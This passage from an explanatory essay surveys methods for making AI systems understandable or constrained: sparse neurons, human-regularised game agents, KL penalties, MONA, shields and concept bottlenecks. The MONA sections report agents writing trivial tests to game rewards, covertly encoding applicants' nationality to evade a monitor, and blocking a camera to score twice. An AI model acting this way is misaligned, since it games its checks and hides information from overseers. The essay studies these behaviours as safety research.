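The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

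In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer were enough for each token. If 320 neurons matter in one layer and 320 in the next, there are 102,400 possible links between them. The whole quotation circuit, by contrast, has nine edges. So even if every neuron in a dense model is readable, sparse training still provides a short list of connections.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where there is more need to save space, and not in the neurons. If that is right, these numbers would still mix several concepts even if each neuron represented only one. Sparse training affects these lists too, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in them.

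The results for single weights are consistent with this. Almost no weights in Pythia-70m had a robust explanation, but a neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and the total can be meaningful even if no single term is. Pythia-70m is also a small, older model, so its results may not apply to the models Cammarata examined.

Anthropic's work on ordinary neurons has the practical advantage of using existing models, which don't have to be retrained with 100 times the compute. Shone and Dunlap found that although a single fact usually involves many neurons, most of them represent concepts related to it. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer the models' behaviour. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers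 trained on labelled examples.

This makes ordinary neurons the better place to start for models already in use. Sparse models are more useful for study because they are small enough for people to follow a computation from start to finish and then look for the same pattern in a dense model. In an informal post, the OpenAI team similarly calls having to train a new model a "downside of our approach", which it accepts because the circuits are so clean.

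## Game-playing systems kept close to human play

Sparse training makes a network's inner workings easier to follow. A designer can instead leave the network opaque and restrict its behaviour. One such restriction keeps the system's actions close to what people would do, so that people can often predict its next action from their own experience. Games are a good place to study this because researchers have trained strong programs both with and without records of human play.

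### Go, with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its neural networks had learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started from random weights and the rules of the game, and learned only by playing against itself, which researchers call self-play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

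That score doesn't measure how much the human games weakened AlphaGo, because the two programs also differed in other ways. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network, and it used one network instead of two. Silver and colleagues tested these changes separately and found that each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The combined lead of about 1,200 points would by itself predict about 999 wins in 1,000 games.

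AlphaGo Master gives a fairer comparison, because it had the same type of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and quick simulated games to judge positions, so either these features or the human games may have held it back.

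The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's type only to imitate experts. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours, although the imitation network remained better at predicting expert moves. This shows that imitation alone produces a weaker player than self-play does, but not whether a program that starts with human games and then plays itself remains weaker in the long run.

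AlphaGo didn't test a restriction either, because nothing held it to human moves after its early training. In its second game against Lee it played "move 37", which surprised him and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use that move as their main example of machine knowledge that people lacked. To keep a program close to human play, designers have to keep pushing it toward human moves throughout training.

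### Why self-play does badly among people

In a balanced two-player contest such as Go, a program that plays well enough won't lose on average against any opponent. This isn't true of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. A player needs 18 of the 34 "supply centres" to win, and can hardly get them without help. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit's move, including a rival's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their orders alone.

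In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, winning all 13 of its games as Austria. In the seven-player game, scores add up to 100%, so a player as good as the others averages about 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent trained on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

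DORA therefore played well with copies of itself and badly with others. The researchers attribute this to Diplomacy having many workable sets of conventions. Suppose two allies want to take a province. The northern unit can attack while the southern one supports it, or the southern unit can attack with northern support. Either plan works if both players expect it, but if both units give support, nobody attacks. Self-play settles on a convention that may differ from the human one. Even two DORAs trained from different random starts did badly with each other. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

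### A penalty for unusual moves

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, described an agent called Diplodocus that keeps human play in view throughout training. They first trained a network to imitate people. For any action a, meaning a full set of orders for one turn, it gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose it. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

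Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here Q(a) is the score the agent expects after action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the human one:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as the agent gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose, and becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the human policy.

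At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that Q(a) − λ × log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, and rearranging gives the solution:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The sign ∝ means the agent computes the right-hand side for each action and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. In the real game, Q(a) also depends on what the other six players do, so the program repeats the calculation for all seven players many times, until their policies are consistent with one another.

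Suppose there are only two actions. People choose the usual one 90% of the time, and it has an expected score of 0.5. They choose the unusual one 10% of the time, and it has an expected score of 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the odds of the unusual action are (0.1/0.9) × e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.30, so the agent chooses it 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × e^(0.1/0.01) ≈ 2,447, and the agent chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. The table gives the quantity the agent maximises for three possible policies.

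| How often the agent picks the unusual action | Expected score | Divergence | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like people | 0.510 | 0 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 23% | 0.523 | 0.073 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| Always | 0.600 | 2.303 | 0.370 | 0.577 |

The formula also lets people separate the influence of human habit from that of expected score. On a log scale, the agent's preference for action a over action b is the sum of a human-habit term, log(τ(a)/τ(b)), and an advantage term, (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ. In the example with λ = 0.1, habit contributes −2.2 and advantage +1, so the agent favours b, the action humans choose more often. Someone reviewing a strange order could see that the agent chose it for its expected score, but not why the agent expected that score, because Q comes from an opaque network.

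### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, trained with weaker ("Low") and stronger ("High") penalties; DORA; and BRBot, which was trained to get the best results against a pure imitation of people. The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

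| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The researchers warn that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

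Another agent, DNVI, shows why the penalty has to continue during self-play. Like AlphaGo, it began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play without the penalty. It became worse at predicting human moves during training, as DORA did, while Diplodocus-High stayed good at it. Against a mixed group of other agents, DNVI scored 15% and Diplodocus-High 28%.

Staying close to human play therefore didn't make the agent weaker here, but Diplomacy suits the method because a player who misjudges people loses. The final agent was also only weakly restricted when choosing its own orders after the first turn. It used λ = 0.0001, at which an extra 0.001 of expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. The larger values of λ mattered mainly in training and in predicting the other players.

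A moderate penalty can also help in games with no cooperation. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took a chess network that imitated players rated around 1900 and let it search a few moves ahead, with a penalty for straying from its original choices. It then matched 54.3% of such players' moves, up from 53.2%. With a weaker penalty, the figure fell to 52.4%. Search also made the network much stronger, and with some settings it won more than 90% of games against the original version while still predicting human moves better. Search probably improves prediction because good players look ahead too, so a program that only copies their moves misses part of how they play.

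Even a system that played exactly like a human would be only partly predictable. The best current model of human chess moves is Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026). Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) tested it on fast games by players rated above 3000 on the website Lichess, and its first choice matched the player's move 60.1% of the time. Adding a chess engine's evaluations raised this to 66.1%, leaving about a third of the moves unpredicted.

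### The same penalty in language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have used this penalty for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version. One model learns to score answers as people would, and the language model learns to maximise that score minus β times its divergence from a reference model. The reference is usually a copy of the language model from before this stage, when it had learned mostly from written text and example answers. If the new model gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference gives it 5%, the penalty for choosing that token is β × log 4, or about 0.14 when β is 0.1.

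The penalty's main purpose is to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring. If the scorer overrated answers full of reassuring phrases, an unrestricted model might learn to write little else. The penalty discourages such text because the reference model rarely produces it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also mentions stable training and fluent text as common reasons for including the penalty.

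Recent training methods differ on whether to keep the penalty. Several methods for training models to reason have dropped it so that the model can explore more freely. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers, because there is no learned scorer to exploit, and that removing it saves memory and computing. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.4% on mathematics problems with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

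Other papers give reasons to keep the penalty. *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, reports better reasoning without the penalty but better results on general tests with it. *SpatialThinker* (2025) found that a small penalty helped with spatial questions, especially three-dimensional ones. The recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model, because otherwise the penalty increasingly dominates and learning slows. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between resets, but the model can still end up far from its starting point.

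The penalty also doesn't reliably prevent the problem it was meant for, which is models exploiting mistakes in how they are scored. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to score well with a weaker judge, then checked the results with a stronger one. The models exploited the weaker judge's mistakes to a similar degree at all four penalty strengths tested, and with no penalty. A misleading answer can be written in ordinary prose, so a model can earn an undeserved score while staying close to its reference model.

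### Familiar behaviour and understood reasoning

The penalty compares only the probabilities of actions, so two networks could choose the same moves equally often but compute them in different ways. Someone who watches Diplodocus support a neighbour's attack may assume the usual motive, an alliance. The agent might instead be drawing the neighbour's army away from a border it plans to cross. A series of familiar moves can also form an unfamiliar plan. Staying close to human play doesn't rule out betrayal, because human players betray their allies too.

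A game-playing system can share human concepts without having seen any human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations.

Results were more mixed for another network that plays at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or may store the same ones in a form that the researchers' method couldn't read. Either way, an observer couldn't tell how the network had chosen its moves just by recognising them.

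### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

A system restricted to current human practice can't use ideas that people don't yet have. Schut and colleagues instead tried to add to human knowledge by extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to some of the world's best chess players.

They represented a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero searches ahead from a position, it produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers' program looked for a v with as few nonzero entries as possible that satisfied

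v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. For plans that work by avoiding something, the program reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a direction's concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it had learned the concept on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining direction more accurately than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

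Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles on these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
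|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural bishop move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

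Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because the lessons encouraged them to look for strange moves. A comparison group of players who studied unrelated positions would have helped to rule out these explanations. The researchers made such a comparison only with the early versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

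Players can also match AlphaZero's move without understanding it, and their comments help show whether they understood. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a weak square and prepared a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". The purpose of that move was clear to the player, but what the puzzles for a single concept have in common is less clear, even to the researchers.

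If the results hold up, designers needn't permanently limit systems to today's human concepts. They could let an unrestricted system look for new ideas, teach those ideas to the people who oversee a restricted system, and let the restricted system use each idea once the overseers can apply it to new cases. This would be slow, since even the grandmasters, who are among the best learners in chess, missed about half of the puzzles after their lessons.

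## Limiting an agent to steps whose purpose an overseer can see

A penalty for unusual moves limits each action but not the plan that the actions form. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to restrict the plans themselves. Their method trains an agent to look only one step ahead and rewards it for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later.

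MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. An agent can do this in a single step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. In the multi-step kind, an early step earns little by itself but makes a high reward possible later, perhaps by interfering with how people measure success. Designers can patch the reward only if someone notices the problem, and a plan spread over many steps is harder to notice.

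### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows from it. In situation sₜ, the agent learns to choose the action aₜ that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ × r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² × r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for one step, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number, the approval A:

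r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose a company trains an agent to answer customers and rewards it with their average satisfaction rating, from 0 to 1. The agent first decides who will receive the survey, and then answers the customers. With γ = 1 and invented figures, the two objectives lead to different first steps:

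| First step | Immediate reward | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey everyone | 0 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Survey only customers who say thank you | 0 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours the second option because the step is rewarded for the inflated rating it makes possible. MONA favours the first option, surveying everyone, as long as the overseer sees more point in it, even if the overseer doesn't realise that the second is a trick.

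Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA training gives an agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so it may learn to make a step look better than it is.

### Three tests

The researchers gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards in two of their three test tasks. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the agent learned about the first.

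In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and this score served as the approval. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

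In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why its agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the agent had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. The team hadn't tried scoring for correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write bad tests, but the good tests depended partly on the scoring model's preference for thoroughness and the agent's existing tendencies.

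In the other language-model task, the agent summarised an invented loan application and then decided whether to lend, using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the decision marked as correct, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

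The ordinary agent scored far more than 0.4, yet the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality in its summaries without mentioning it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the "right" answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change, so nationality wasn't affecting its decisions.

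In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, an agent can learn to conceal information even when nobody penalises it for being open.

The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the first one going in. The designers wanted the agent to stop at one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then score twice. The approval for each step was the future reward that a well-behaved program could expect after it. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, but MONA didn't. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera when training began, which is good evidence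 that MONA changes what training rewards rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

This approval was unrealistically good, because the well-behaved program had been trained on a correct reward that real designers wouldn't have. An agent could have solved the task by copying that program. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added random errors to the approval and, to compensate, let the agent look more than one step ahead in training. Lindner told Filan that the agent still behaved well when it looked roughly 5 to 15 steps ahead. It was incompetent with a shorter horizon and very noisy approval, and it blocked the camera with a longer horizon. He accepted that random errors are an easy test, since a real overseer's mistakes may all be biased in the same direction.

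The team also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent. More realistic tests are still missing, and Lindner said the team had hoped to include some, but training language models on tasks with many steps was too difficult when the project began.

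### Approval without outcomes

An overseer could try to judge steps more accurately by checking how they turn out, but this can bring back reward hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the lending decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality without mentioning it.

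A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice that a summary contains hidden information and correctly forecast a high reward, without anyone telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the hidden information.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of approving an agent's steps by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't carry out. In a looser method, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, the overseer judges how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the final reward, which is ordinary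 reinforcement learning.

Filan observed that an overseer with a middling amount of foresight is the most dangerous, because they may foresee a plan's good result but not the bad way it will be achieved. For example, if an agent proposes setting up a subsidiary, the overseer might correctly predict higher profits without foreseeing that they will come from fraud. An overseer with less foresight wouldn't predict the profits, so wouldn't approve the plan because of them, and one with more would foresee the fraud and reject the plan. Lindner thought the middling cases less likely than the other two, but had no general method for designing approval that avoids them.

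Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested the grid task with approval from a trained program instead of an ideal one. The program estimated the probability that a step belonged to good behaviour and the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
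| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows aren't an independent replication, because Heath calculated them from the original team's released data. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The result does show that replacing ideal approval with something people could build is a substantial problem in itself.

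### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

An agent trained with MONA will avoid even a very good step, as it would a harmful one, if the overseer can't see its purpose. Suppose the customer-service agent could begin by asking every customer an odd question, and the answers would help it enough to raise the rating honestly to 0.90. If the overseer sees no purpose in the question and gives it an approval of 0.3, the agent will prefer the ordinary survey.

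Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that it was a good example, because the commentators seemed to grasp the move fairly well once they saw it. Go programs have found other moves that make sense to people only after about ten further moves. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement of positions as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would directly measure how much playing strength is lost under the restriction, in a game where the winner is always clear.

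A MONA agent can still become better than its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each step, and training finds the best action by that measure, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Lindner compared overseeing the agent to supervising research, where he can recognise a student's excellent proposal even if he couldn't have thought of it himself.

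An agent that looks further ahead is usually, but not always, more capable and less safe. In an example Lindner gave, the rewards along one path are 1, −10 and 100, and along the other −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares totals of −9 and 9 and takes the second. If it looks three steps ahead, it compares 91 and −91 and takes the first again. A short-sighted agent can find a good or a harmful plan by luck, so the researchers couldn't prove that MONA rules out multi-step reward hacking. MONA removes the incentive, but an agent could still have picked up the behaviour elsewhere.

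Someone also has to judge the steps, which Lindner expects to take more resources than the simpler training saves. The overseer must also make each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, and nobody knows how short that is for a very capable agent. According to Lindner, training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is already close to MONA. The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters for agents that work for longer. He imagines stopping an agent after an hour to judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work all day and judge the result.

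In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it, because the failures the monitor misses can survive the training.

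### Shields

A simpler way to restrict an agent is to forbid certain actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described a shield, a small component that blocks unsafe actions both while the agent learns and afterwards. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the action the agent chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent itself can be an opaque neural network.

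The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and tries to save energy by learning how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Each second, up to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out.

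The shield has to act before the tank is nearly full. If the valve opens at 93 litres and no water flows out, the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. If it opens at 94, the level can reach 100, which is against the rules, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. It also keeps an open valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing at 3 could empty the tank in three seconds.

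A program derives these limits by treating the task as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks only the actions that could lead to any other state. For the tank, the game has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always enforces the rules if its model of the environment is correct. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102.

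Because shields need such a model, they are easier to use for water tanks than for agents that browse the web or write software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several barriers to adding a shield to existing training software, even for simpler tasks. It names TEMPEST as the only available tool for building shields when outcomes depend partly on chance, and introduces software that connects TEMPEST to a standard interface for training agents.

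In the grid task, a shield could stop the agent from blocking the camera, but only if a designer had thought of that trick and written a rule against it. MONA works without such a rule, but MONA agents tried reward hacking during training before learning not to, whereas a correct shield would have prevented even the first attempt. A designer could use both, with a shield for known dangers and MONA for plans nobody has anticipated.

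### Understanding a boundary and understanding a choice

Anyone who reads the tank's rules can predict that the valve will never open at 95 litres, but they can't predict whether it will open at 60 or explain why it did. The shield makes only the boundary understandable. The agent's choices inside it may depend on a pattern in the heater's energy use that no person has noticed.

MONA goes a little further, because an overseer can give a reason for approving each step. That reason explains why training encouraged the step, but the agent may have chosen it for another reason, and MONA does not make the network's computation readable. Suppose the overseer approves the step "survey everyone who is a customer" because it gives a fair sample. The network may have learned only that steps containing the word "everyone" tend to be approved, and it would then also send everyone a confidential file.

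The experiments also didn't measure whether people could understand the agents better. Approval came from a language model in the programming and loan tasks, and from a calculation in the grid. The clearest evidence about an agent's choices came from changing the nationality on a loan application and checking whether the decision changed. That test works equally well on an agent trained without MONA.

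## Forcing predictions through named concepts: knee X-rays and bird photographs

An overseer can approve every step an agent takes without knowing what its network responds to. A designer can make what the network responds to visible by having it score a list of named concepts and basing the answer only on those scores. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck model. Early versions from 2009 recognised faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea, and later work has mostly tried to fix problems with that version. The Moorfields tissue map was the same kind of bottleneck, but it labelled each point of a scan instead of the whole image.

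### Two networks and two losses

A concept network g takes an image x and gives a score to each concept, such as "bone spurs" or "black wing". An answer network f then makes the prediction ŷ from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Every training image needs a label for each concept as well as the right answer. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the answer loss, L_Y, measures how far the prediction is from the right answer.

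Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the networks. In independent training, g learns from images and concept labels, while f learns separately from the true concept labels and the answers. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes. In joint training, both learn at once, and the program minimises

L_Y + λ × L_C

Here λ sets how much concept mistakes count. If it were 0, training would ignore the concept labels and produce an ordinary network.

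### Accuracy on knees and birds

The knee data consisted of 36,369 X-rays, which the models had to grade for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root mean square error for knees, in grades, and the share of birds that each model misidentified.

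| Model | Knee error | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, which is unsurprising because radiologists work out the grade from these same findings. It did reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, but the concept labels themselves did not cause the drop. A network that had to predict the attributes but could ignore them when choosing a species was wrong only 16.2% of the time.

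A bottleneck can also protect a model from misleading patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the concept network had learned to recognise each colour against many backgrounds.

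The researchers also used probes to try to recover the concepts from ordinary networks. The probes got about 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

The bird result has a weakness. The labels for individual photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had. A network could therefore get "black wing" right by recognising a crow, even when the wing was out of view. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that knee X-rays with the same grade can have different findings, so this shortcut wouldn't work as well on the knee data.

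### Correcting a concept

Suppose an answer network uses only two findings, each scored from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

The concept network scores an X-ray 2 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the predicted grade is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a fault in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade falls to 1.4, and the contribution from narrowing stays at 1.2. She can also test how much the prediction depends on a score by entering values she doesn't believe.

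In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, correcting just two findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, made the corrections by replacing the scores with the recorded labels, so the result assumes that the person making corrections is always right. The answer network in the experiment was a small neural network. Corrections helped less when it was replaced with a linear formula like the one above, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

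The effect of corrections also depended on the training method. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten findings were correct, because its answer network was trained on true labels. In a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the scores carried information beyond the findings they named.

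### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Suppose severe arthritis depends on both bone spurs and cysts, but the concept list includes only spurs. Joint training might lead the concept network to give a spur score of 0.97 to knees with a spur alone and 0.83 to knees with both. Both scores count as "spur present", so the network's measured concept accuracy is perfect. But the answer network can learn that 0.97 means moderate disease and 0.83 means severe disease.

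A radiologist now examines a knee that the model scored 0.83 for a spur, agrees that the spur is there, and changes the score to 1. The prediction drops from severe to moderate, even though she agreed with the model about the spur. This is leakage, which cannot be detected from the concept's label or accuracy.

Keeping the answer out of the concept network's training doesn't prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on the scores, distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how close the first network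 came to classifying each image as a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about the digit's shape.

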